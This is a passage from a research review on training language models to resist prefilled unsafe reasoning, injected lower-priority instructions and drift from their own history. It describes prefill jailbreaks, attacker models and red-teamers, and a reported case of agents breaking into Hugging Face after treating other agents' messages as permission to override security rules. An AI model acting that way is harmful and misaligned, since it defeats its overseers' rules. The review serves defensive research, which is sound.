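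A model that recovers once might still follow the bad reasoning if it is prefilled again. Peng and colleagues tested this by reinserting the prefill after the model responded, for up to three rounds. The share of safe answers fell from 79.2% to 69.7% with DAPO alone, but only from 98.7% to 97.4% with RECAP.

A harsher test replaced the reasoning entirely, so the model had to answer without any thinking of its own. After RECAP, the Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time and the Qwen model 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after DAPO. RECAP evidently taught the models to write a safe answer directly after unsafe reasoning. This protection is useful, but it makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model will do, because the answer no longer follows from it.

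The content of the prefills mattered more than their presence. In a separate experiment on the Llama model, training with safe reasoning as a prefill made the model less safe than training with no prefill. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model earned its reward by following the safe text, so it never learned to correct anything. Prefilling every harmful request also worked less well than prefilling half of them, because it gave the model no practice in starting safely by itself.

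Every prefill in RECAP's main training set points the wrong way, so a model could learn the shortcut of doing the opposite of whatever its reasoning first suggests. The half of the prompts without prefills works against this, since there the model has to act on its own reasoning. But the tests described here do not show how a RECAP model treats sound reasoning that someone else wrote. Cheng and colleagues saw a loss with correct drafts, which suggests that this is worth checking.

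### Borrowed mistakes and the model's own

RECAP trains on prefills from other models, but their source may not matter much for the study's own tests. A Qwen3-4B trained on prefills from a small Llama model gave safe answers to 99.7% of requests with prefilled reasoning, the same rate as when it was trained on prefills from a Qwen model. But an agent's history usually contains its own mistakes, which may look quite different from another model's prefills.

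Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Self-ReSET*. During training, a monitoring model marks where the policy's own reasoning turns unsafe. The method cuts the reasoning there, stores the fragment and later makes the policy continue from it, rewarding a good final answer. The store holds 256 fragments and drops the oldest first, so the fragments stay close to the policy's current mistakes.

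They compared this with DAPO and with their own reproduction of RECAP, whose code was not yet public. The table shows the percentage of safe answers when the models continued from 500 tokens of their own unsafe reasoning, which they had produced in response to jailbreak prompts.

| Base model | Before | DAPO | RECAP (reproduced) | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
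| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

These rates are far below the 98% in the original study. Part of the gap must come from the harder prompts, since each one had already drawn a model into unsafe reasoning. The comparison also favours Self-ReSET, which trained on this kind of fragment. Yet the reproduced RECAP was no better than plain DAPO on Qwen3-8B, and on ordinary jailbreak prompts it was slightly worse (80.2% against 82.8%). Training a model on mistakes it didn't make itself seems to teach it less about its own mistakes as it gets better at reasoning, although three models are too few to show a trend.

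Even Self-ReSET usually fails when the harmful purpose emerges only gradually in the reasoning. The two distilled models trained with it gave safe answers 23.5% and 37% of the time, while no other method exceeded 10.5%.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning that errs and corrects itself

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and SFT may be able to teach the same skill if its examples contain recoveries. Recovery examples for ordinary answers use this idea, and *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning. A teacher model edited existing examples of sound safety reasoning, adding a lapse in the middle followed by a correction. In 800 examples, the reasoning drifts toward helping with a harmful request and is then corrected. In another 200, it raises doubts about helping with a harmless request and then concludes that the model should help.

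AdvChain's training maximizes $\log P(c_{\text{adv}}, a \mid x)$, where $x$ is the request, $c_{\text{adv}}$ is the whole chain of reasoning and $a$ is the answer. Unlike RECAP, it therefore trains the model to write the lapse as well as the correction. This could make lapses more common, but the model's answers to plain harmful requests suggest it usually recovers. On the benchmark that Peng and colleagues also used, the attack success rate for a 7B model distilled from R1 fell from 45% to 2%.

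Zhu and colleagues then tested 150 cases in which the prefilled reasoning started out safe and turned towards compliance. Training on AdvChain lowered the attack success rate on the 7B model from 74.7% to 9.3%. STAR-1, a dataset of about the same size whose reasoning never goes wrong, lowered it only to 54.7%. On Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 30.0% to 8.7% with AdvChain and to 12.7% with STAR-1. AdvChain hardly raised unnecessary refusals (from 16.8% to 18.0% on the 7B model and from 10.8% to 12.5% on Qwen3-4B), while STAR-1 more than doubled them. Mathematics and coding scores changed by two points or less.

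AdvChain took its requests, and the reasoning it rewrote, from STAR-1 data, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the corrections. But a teacher model wrote both the training lapses and the test cases, probably in a similar style. Zhu and colleagues also left the other methods at their default settings and trained AdvChain with a learning rate 20 times the rate recommended for STAR-1.

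### Differences due to data and differences due to method

The effects of data are clearest when the training method stays fixed. Adding bad prefills to DAPO raised safety under prefilled reasoning by 18 to 20 points, while using safe prefills instead turned a benefit into a loss. Within AdvChain's 1,000 examples, a larger share of temptations lowered attack success, and a larger share of hesitations lowered unnecessary refusals.

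*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same STAR-1 prompts. Reinforcement learning led to higher scores on both safety benchmarks, which are scored from 0 to 1. On an R1-distilled Qwen 7B, SFT raised the scores from 0.37 and 0.26 to 0.76 and 0.59, while reinforcement learning raised them to 0.78 and 0.66. On Qwen3-8B, SFT reached 0.78 and 0.51, and reinforcement learning reached 0.81 and 0.58. Reinforcement learning also preserved the distilled model's reasoning scores somewhat better.

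These advantages are much smaller than the effect of the SFT dataset. When Jia and colleagues replaced STAR-1 with another safety dataset, SafeChain, the distilled model's score on the first benchmark stayed at 0.37, and Qwen3-8B's dropped from 0.73 to 0.49. The base model mattered too. STAR-1 improved the R1-distilled model by 0.39 but IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02, perhaps because the dataset contains reasoning from R1.

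Peng and colleagues found a much larger gap between the methods, with DAPO about 21 points ahead of SFT on prefilled reasoning. Neither comparison isolates the method completely. SFT learns to copy written answers, while reinforcement learning learns from a reward model, so even with identical prompts the two rely on different judgements of what a good answer is. Jia and colleagues also ran no targeted attacks, so their result provides little evidence about resistance to prefills.

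RECAP and AdvChain used different base models and prefills, so their results don't show which method works better. A fair test would use the same model and the same flawed reasoning for both methods, fine-tuning one copy of the model on written corrections and rewarding another copy for finding its own corrections.

### What open models do with prefilled reasoning

RECAP and competing methods are research methods applied to small models. The best evidence on the large open models people use comes from Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, who prefilled the reasoning of several. GPT-OSS 120B complied with 25% of harmful requests, compared with 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. When GPT-OSS resisted, it usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. It lost almost all of this protection when it did not reason.

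These rates allow many attempts per request and count harmful material in the reasoning even when the final answer is a refusal, which happened often with the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models. Peng and colleagues judged only the final answer, so a model could do very well on their test and badly on this one. The stricter rule makes sense for an open model, because whoever runs it can read the reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to close this gap by keeping RECAP's prefills but rewarding the reasoning along with the answer.

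The 25% for GPT-OSS also applies only to prefills that weren't tailored to a particular model. Prefills tailored to GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of requests. Its reasoning protects it much better from generic prefills than from text that resembles its own thinking, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in smaller models.

### In the weights or in the act of reasoning?

The RECAP models stayed safe when they had no chance to reason, but GPT-OSS did not. Models can therefore resist through different mechanisms, depending on how developers trained them. GPT-OSS seems to have learned to check requests during its reasoning, so without the reasoning the check doesn't happen. RECAP trained a more direct link from a harmful request to a safe answer, regardless of the reasoning.

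RECAP also changed the model's reasoning. On jailbreak prompts without a prefill, the model reconsidered its course in 74.2% of cases after RECAP, compared with 43.9% after DAPO alone. When the reasoning started from a prefill, about two-thirds of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of what the model wrote, so the model was not only reacting to the switch from the inserted text to its own. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compares several safety training methods and finds that they can change behaviour substantially without consistently making the reasoning more deliberative.

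In the test with fully replaced reasoning, the model still chose the first words of its answer, where ordinary safety training is strongest. This weakens the evidence for resistance in the weights. Even DAPO without prefills kept 70% to 73% of answers safe in this test. Prefilling the start of the answer as well would show how much of RECAP's protection remains when the model controls neither that nor its reasoning.

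All of this training also concerns harmful requests, where the right answer is clear from the request alone. A trading agent that has inherited the wrong portfolio can't tell from the latest message that its course is wrong. Learning to override bad reasoning also wouldn't help an agent whose reasoning was already right, as in some of the trading runs.

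## Does training on system-prompt priority carry over to an agent's own history?

Developers also train models to decide which instruction to follow when two conflict. This training makes models much better at resisting users and tool outputs that contradict the system prompt, but there is little evidence so far that it makes them better at departing from their own past actions. For example, it may not help an agent whose system prompt tells it to pursue profit but whose log is full of low-emission investments, even though that agent seems to face the same kind of conflict.

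### How priority training works

Early chat models gave much the same weight to a developer's rules, a user's request and a sentence on a web page. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to follow an explicit order of priority, with system messages first, then user messages, then third-party content such as search results. A model should follow lower-priority instructions that fit the higher-priority ones and ignore those that conflict with them.

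The OpenAI researchers generated two kinds of training examples. For instructions that fit together, they split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For instructions that conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. They used other models to write the conflicting messages, and trained one of them with reinforcement learning to hide effective instructions in search results.

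"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated model, but its comparison isolates the effect of the hierarchy examples unusually well because the baseline model had similar fine-tuning without them. Those examples improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. Describing the order of priority in the system prompt was much less effective. The trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks.

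### Rewarding the right choice under attack

OpenAI's later method, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge*, relies on reinforcement learning. The order now has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. The rule starts from the set $R_0$ of all possible responses and works down the levels. If $A_i$ is the set of responses that the instructions at level $i$ allow, then

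$$R_i = \begin{cases} R_{i-1} & \text{if no response in } R_{i-1} \text{ is also in } A_i \\ R_{i-1} \cap A_i & \text{if at least one is} \end{cases}$$

Each level in an instruction hierarchy can narrow the options that higher levels allow, but it can't permit anything they forbid. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. When a student asks for just the answer, the tutor should offer a hint instead.

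Rewarding a model for following the higher-priority instruction can go wrong in several ways. The model may fail because the task is hard rather than because it chose the wrong instruction, a judge model may misread a subtle conflict, and refusing everything may earn a high reward. Guo and colleagues therefore chose easy tasks that a short program can check, such as including a certain word or writing valid JSON.

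A language model first writes a high-priority instruction for each task and a program that checks replies, leaving a slot for a lower-priority message. The program checks only whether the reply obeys the high-priority instruction, so it works whatever message fills the slot. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes that message. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the reply passes, and revises the message within a fixed budget. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the program's scores are used as the reward. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

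After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and it stayed as helpful as before. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack both versions, with bounties for success and unlimited revisions. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The protection is incomplete, since a new attacker model trained specifically against the improved version succeeded increasingly often as its training went on.

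To control over-refusal, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure. In one, the system prompt contains a password but says it isn't confidential. The table shows the effect of removing these tasks from the training mix. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| Training tasks | Resistance to conflicting instructions | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests |
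|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

The second model is slightly better on resistance and safety but much less useful, so a developer who looked only at the first two would choose it. Even the model trained on all the tasks did slightly worse in ordinary conversation than the original GPT-5-Mini. Its win rate against the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with a copy trained for as long on other tasks, so the extra training itself may account for some of the changes.

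One of their results suggests that priority training can improve some parts of the priority order without changing others. In conversations written by human attackers, the score rose from 84% to 95% when system and user instructions conflicted, and from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted. It stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted.

### Reasoning about conflicts and a missing kind of conflict

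Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to think about how the instructions relate before answering. They took about 7,200 tasks with checkable constraints in the system prompt and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system prompt. For example, a system prompt might ask for at least eight highlighted sections while the user asks for no special formatting. They rewarded the model if its answer satisfied the system prompt.

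Their results separate the effects of reasoning, a reminder in the prompt, and the training. The reminder tells the model to think about how the two prompts relate and to give the system prompt priority. The table shows scores on the conflict cases of IHEval, a benchmark for instruction hierarchies.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.1% | 42.9% |
| Reasoning | 34.8% | 71.1% |
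| Reasoning and reminder | 46.5% | 91.0% |
| Reasoning, reminder and priority training | 63.5% | 92.5% |

The training added 17 points beyond the gains from reasoning and the reminder for the older Qwen3-8B, but less than two for the newer model, because it already resolved nearly all the conflicts when it reasoned and had a clear reminder. Training with random rewards did not improve IHEval scores, so the 8B model's improvement came from rewarding the right choice, not just from more practice. SFT on a larger model's worked answers to the same prompts also improved hierarchy scores, but full fine-tuning of this kind substantially damaged general reasoning.

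IHEval includes conflicts that involve the conversation history, which makes it more relevant to agents than most benchmarks of instruction priority. But its overall score combines these with conflicts from users and tools, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model resists its own earlier turns.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, looked for kinds of conflict missing from existing training data. They divide a task into its goal, such as summarizing a paper, and its constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia included conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

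Chen and colleagues filled the gap with artificial pairs of text-processing instructions. The system prompt might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. If $T_s$ and $T_u$ are the operations that the system prompt $s$ and the user message $u$ request, the right response is $T_s(u)$ and the wrong one is $T_u(s)$. A program can compute both, so they could build 9,544 preference pairs for DPO without a human or model judging the answers.

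Chen and colleagues measured conflict resistance as performance on a task with a conflict divided by performance on the same task without one. Training raised it by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, on realistic tasks very different from the training examples. Adding the new pairs to part of Nvidia's data raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points more than that data alone, although the combined set was two and a half times as large. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness.

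These pairs teach a model to treat a lower-priority message as material to work on, even when it is worded as a command. An agent should treat its own history in much the same way, as a record it can use but doesn't have to continue. It is an open question whether models trained on these pairs do this.

### Where an agent's own turns stand

Published orders of priority differ on where they rank a model's own turns. In Wallace and colleagues' example conversation, model outputs rank below user messages and above tool outputs. The order in *IH-Challenge* ends with tools and omits the assistant. In OpenAI's Codex, the assistant role comes last. A version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, puts assistant and tool messages together under "No Authority", according to a user who quotes it in the forum thread *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role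 in OpenAI Responses API?*. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains five levels, reports that no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four.

The rank may matter less than the fact that an earlier turn usually contains no instruction. When planted replies say "EU" and the instruction asks for "USA", nobody has told the model to say "EU". In the formula above, those replies rule nothing out, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would answer "USA" after any number of them. But priority training teaches the rule using messages that explicitly tell the model to do something else. A model could learn to recognize and discount such commands without learning anything about a pattern that forms over fifty turns.

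The usual training target for conflicting instructions also doesn't suit an agent's history. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if the lower-priority message weren't there, which works well for an instruction hidden in a web page. An agent that ignored its own history in this way would lose everything it had found out.

In multi-agent systems, the priority of messages from other agents is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, some of them took messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system prompts. Training on conflicting commands might help with those messages because they at least contained a claim of authorization, which an inherited log of trades does not.

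Guo and colleagues' method could cover this case with little change. Researchers could fill the slot with planted assistant turns that break the high-priority instruction, then use the same program to check the next reply. Training would also need tasks in which the history is right and the model should build on it, just as *IH-Challenge* needed tasks in which refusing was wrong.

### A direct comparison of hierarchy and drift

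Menon and colleagues tested whether the models that obey the system prompt also resist drift, using the trading simulation from their takeover experiments. The system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message immediately afterward told the agent to minimize emissions instead. The agent received no further messages supporting either goal. Each model completed ten runs of ten trading steps, and the researchers counted a run as obedient if average drift from the profit goal stayed below 0.2.

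GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run. They also recovered more reliably than the other models after inheriting 30 steps of drift, though GPT-5-mini was less consistent after inheriting a temporary goal. If Menon and colleagues had tested only these two models, priority training would look like a very good explanation.

The other models don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient to the system prompt, yet it adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift and stuck to its old goal when the system prompt changed. Both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user over the system prompt, but readily adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed after 15 steps of their own work. Reasoning mode made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more obedient to the system prompt, but not Gemini.

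Gemini's behaviour in these two tests is consistent with ranking the user first, the system prompt second and its own history last. Qwen3-235B more often put the system prompt above the user, but it put its own history above the system prompt. A model can therefore get the order of system prompt and user wrong but the order of system prompt and history right, or the reverse. The ranking does not fully describe Gemini, which was steered by a history from another model when it ran without reasoning.

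Menon and colleagues conclude that hierarchy and drift resistance have only a limited correlation, and that a stronger hierarchy may help explain the GPT models' resistance but probably not the other models'. The evidence covers only seven variants from four companies, so it can't support much more than that. The hierarchy test is also hard to interpret, because an agent that does what its user plainly asks may be trying to help rather than ignoring its instructions. Menon and colleagues consider this possibility, and also that some models suspected they were being tested.

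### Resisting users, resisting tools and the effect of position

If obeying the system prompt were one general ability, models that resist users who contradict the system prompt should also resist tool outputs that contradict the user. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured both in 32 model configurations. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, and followed the user's request in 69.6% of conflicts with tool output.

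The two scores correlate strongly across models, at 0.83, so one is a fairly good guide to the other. The exceptions are still large. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tools, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 77.7% and 32.6%. Scores also depend on the test. Qwen3-235B came last of all 32 configurations, with 60.4% and 5.4%, although it was among the more obedient models in Menon and colleagues' simulation. (The two studies may have used different versions of the model.)

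Models refused 94.0% of the time when a tool output told them to close other customers' support tickets, but they kept to the right language only 45.9% of the time when it told them to change the language of their reply. They seem to resist unauthorized instructions best when following them would also do damage. Many habits that an agent picks up from its history are as harmless as a change of language, so the agent may fail to resist them too.

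Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception. It resisted every conflicting tool output in *IH-Benchmark*, including the ones about language, but followed the neutral instruction to say "USA" in only about 60% of trials in Camassa and Shiller's planted-turn test. The tests differ in many ways, and the second put its instruction in a user message. Still, the results suggest that a model can resist every conflicting tool output and yet be influenced by its own apparent replies.

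Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, asked what makes a model follow a higher-ranked source when it does. A system prompt differs from other messages because it comes at the start, has its own technical role and is worded as a policy. They varied these features separately while keeping the text of each instruction fixed, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, with reasoning on and off where possible. Each model had to choose between incompatible instructions, such as which file to write to.

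Model families differed greatly in how often they followed an operator's instruction over a later, conflicting one. The operator's instruction was in the system or developer message, and the conflicting one came from a user, a tool or a saved note. Among replies that followed one of the two, the Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction 6% to 17% of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages, which probably explains part of the difference, though the families also use different chat formats. Including replies that followed neither instruction lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%.

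Position mattered even for gpt-oss. These models followed the operator's instruction over the competing one 12 to 20 percentage points more often when it came last rather than first. They also responded to its role. When the instruction came last, they followed it about 88% of the time in the developer role, compared with 54% to 63% when the same words were in a labelled user message.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, however, an instruction at the start took precedence less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in a labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points and appeared in every model, with or without reasoning. The chat formats also place tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the cause could be the instruction's position relative to those descriptions rather than its role.

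An agent's system prompt is at the start of the context, and every step adds text after it. Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor place for a rule that must still hold at step 300, even in a model with priority training. Their closest test of an agent's own history used the saved note, which was labeled as written by the agent in an earlier session. But the note arrived as a user message and contained an explicit instruction, so the test doesn't show how models treat a pattern in their own turns.

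Two earlier results for gpt-oss-20b fit the idea that priority training covers commands and policies better than it covers history. The model rarely followed Dai and Patel's harmful examples, but a single wrong draft from Cheng and colleagues sharply lowered its accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. The harmful examples clash with a safety policy. An order of priority gives the model no reason to set aside a wrong draft, because the draft doesn't conflict with any instruction. Many other features of the model's training could explain either result.

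### When the system prompt sides with the history

In the cases so far, the system prompt conflicted with the history, and the model should have followed the prompt. A system prompt can also instruct the model to act consistently with its history. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, the model had already taken three harmful actions. Adding one sentence to the system prompt requiring consistency with those actions raised the rate of harmful choices by the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models from 0% to between 91% and 98%.

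Under the rule in *IH-Challenge*, this is close to perfect obedience. The sentence comes from the highest level and rules out both of the safe options. Nothing lower in the order can restore those options unless the model places some limit above the system prompt, such as a trained refusal to cause harm. Priority training might therefore make an agent better at leaving a bad course when the system prompt opposes it, but more likely to stay on that course when the prompt asks for consistency. Ordinary prompts often ask for something similar, such as that a coding agent follow a project's existing conventions.

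This is an inference. Rodríguez Salgado did not compare models with and without priority training, and attributes the effect to the models' skill at following demonstrations. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also made harmful choices in nearly every scenario under the consistency prompt, so the effect isn't limited to the two companies whose models otherwise chose safely. The safety gains in *IH-Challenge* give some reason for concern, because the largest depended on a safety policy in the system prompt. They don't show what the same training does when the prompt asks for consistency and contains no such policy.

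Researchers could test this on an open model, since OpenAI has released the *IH-Challenge* dataset and Zheng and colleagues have released their code and data. They would compare the original model, a copy with priority training, and a copy trained for equally long on instructions that never conflict. Each would face the same harmful histories under a neutral prompt, the consistency prompt, and a prompt stating that earlier actions carry no authority. If priority training makes a model follow the prompt more closely whether the prompt supports or rejects the history, the priority-trained copy should make the most harmful choices under the consistency prompt and the fewest under the no-authority prompt. If all three models did equally badly under the consistency prompt, skill at following demonstrations would be the better explanation.

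A further check would be to move the consistency sentence from the system prompt to a user message, and then to a tool output. If a model follows the sentence because of the priority of the message it appears in, compliance should fall at each step, and priority training should make that decline steeper. If the model is just continuing a pattern, the location of the sentence should matter much less.

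## What does the mixture of training data change, apart from the training method?

New training methods usually come with new training examples, so a gain that researchers credit to the method may be due to the data. To test the effect of the data alone, researchers would keep the base model, the method and the amount of training the same and change only the examples. Two experiments described earlier came close to this, one with reversed preference labels (Blank and colleagues) and one with safe prefills (Peng and colleagues).

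Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test in *ShallowDefend*, keeping the data fixed and changing the method. They trained models on the same conversations with several methods, then tested them on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. SFT raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe replies from 59.9% to 75.9%, while DPO raised it only to 69.4%. On Qwen3-8B, DPO did better, raising the share from 46.1% to 80.2%, compared with 59.9% for SFT. The researchers had to change some methods' settings for Qwen, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, a result about one method on one model may not hold for another model, even with identical data.

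### Preference pairs that discourage imitation

Wan and colleagues found that agents attend heavily to matching positions in their own earlier replies. They call the resulting tendency to imitate those replies conversational inertia, and they built preference pairs to weaken it. At each step of a task, the agent proposed one action after reading its full history and another after reading only the last few rounds. Wan and colleagues assumed that the first action would involve more imitation, so they labelled the second as preferred without needing anyone to judge which was better. They then carried out the first action, so the agent's history filled with the actions they had not preferred.

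The DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\text{short}}\mid C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{\text{short}}\mid C)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\text{long}}\mid C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{\text{long}}\mid C)}\right)$$

where $a^{\text{short}}$ and $a^{\text{long}}$ are the two actions, $C$ is the short history, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $a^{\text{short}}$ more strongly than the reference copy does. Both probabilities depend on the short history, so the model never trains on the long one.

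After training on 8,000 pairs from eight environments, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 64.9 to 67.4 with the last six rounds. Its attention to matching positions fell by more than 10%. The same recipe barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores, which went from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history and from 58.6 to 58.7 with the last six rounds.

Cutting the history helped Qwen more than training did. When the researchers cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds, the untrained model scored 68.9 and the trained one 72.5. In a maze test, they planted four back-and-forth moves. An agent that always saw its last six rounds soon lost sight of the planted moves but still scored only 3.1, presumably because it had already filled those rounds with copies of the loop. The periodic cuts raised the score to 32.8.

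With DPO and the base model fixed, training on pairs that preferred six rounds of history over the full history gave a score of 72.5, while pairs that preferred one round over six gave 70.3. The choice of pairs therefore matters, but the difference doesn't measure imitation alone, because an action based on one round may also be worse for lack of information. A control with randomly labelled pairs would show how much of the gain comes from the labels. Testing on new environments would also help, because the training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests.

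### The same answers under different prompts

Data can also differ only in the prompt that accompanies each answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 answers of a certain length, with an added phrase that asked for shorter or longer answers than the training data contained. When the phrase asked for longer answers, the model learned to be briefer than when the phrase matched the data. Averaged over test prompts, the relation was roughly

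$$\frac{\text{answer length after training}}{\text{answer length before}} \approx \left(\frac{\text{length the training prompt normally elicits}}{\text{length of the training answers}}\right)^{-0.5}$$

Training on answers a quarter as long as the prompt would normally elicit makes the model's answers about half as long. The researchers calculated the exponent separately for five models and got values between −0.42 and −0.47.

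They offer two overlapping explanations. The model assigns a lower probability to an answer that contradicts its prompt, so training on that answer produces a larger correction. Training also ties the new behaviour to one prompt, and behaviour under other prompts may shift with it. If a model learns to write 100 words when asked for a long answer, it may write even less when asked for a short one. If the model learned the training answers perfectly and its behaviour under every other prompt shifted by the same ratio, the exponent would be −1. The observed value suggests that, on a logarithmic scale, about half of the shift carries over to other prompts.

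The model also became worse at following requests about length. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh measured the variation in answer length across prompts as the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. This ratio was 0.81 before training. After training on fairly short answers, it was 0.89 with no added phrase and 0.29 with a phrase that asked for very long answers. The contradictory prompts shifted the average length further, but they gave no advantage when the aim was the shortest possible answer. Compared with the original model, the best result was 19.0% shorter with an added phrase and 20.1% shorter without one.

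Recovery examples pair a good answer with a context that favours a bad one, so they too could make a model less responsive to context in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh propose replacing the added phrase with many examples of the opposite behaviour, though they did not try it. The effect may also occur only for some behaviours. When they trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to coding problems with a faulty test, the resulting models were similar whether the system prompts encouraged or discouraged cheating the test.

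### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way whether or not the prompt contains something irrelevant, such as a user's wrong guess. In the simplest version, the model answers the question without the guess, then SFT trains it to give the same answer when the guess is present. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tests this method under the name BCT, which comes from an earlier study of biased reasoning. It also tests a variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words.

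Their comparison with ordinary SFT varies the source of the answers. In BCT the model being trained writes them, while in the comparison an older model does. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, after separate training runs for wrong guesses and jailbreaks:

| Source of training answers | Resists the user's wrong guess | General knowledge (MMLU) | Jailbreak success | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
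|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Older model | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| The model itself | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

In the first two columns, the older model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on its answers lowered Gemini's general knowledge score by 24 points. In the last two, the older model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and neither source was clearly better, since the safer model also refused more harmless requests. On Gemma 3 4B, the older model's answers gave much better protection: jailbreaks succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.7%. The source of the answers clearly matters, and a model's own answers are not always the best choice.

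*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to prefills. The model learned to respond to a prefilled harmful request as it would have without the prefill, so the training examples were much like recovery examples that use the model's own refusals. After BCT, prefills no longer increased compliance on held-out requests, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. Three methods that match internal states did not help with the same data. They probably had almost nothing to correct, because they compare only the words that both versions of the request share, and those words come before the prefill.

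The training method also mattered in a long conversation. Gemma 3 27B often writes as though distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Over 20 turns of rejection, BCT reduced this distressed writing almost to zero, while the other three methods made it worse.

### Ignoring good hints along with bad ones

A model scores well on these tests by ignoring part of its context, but some of what it ignores may be useful. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four consistency methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was wrong about 80% of the time.

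All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, the drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. This is to be expected, because a model can satisfy all four training objectives by ignoring the suggestion.

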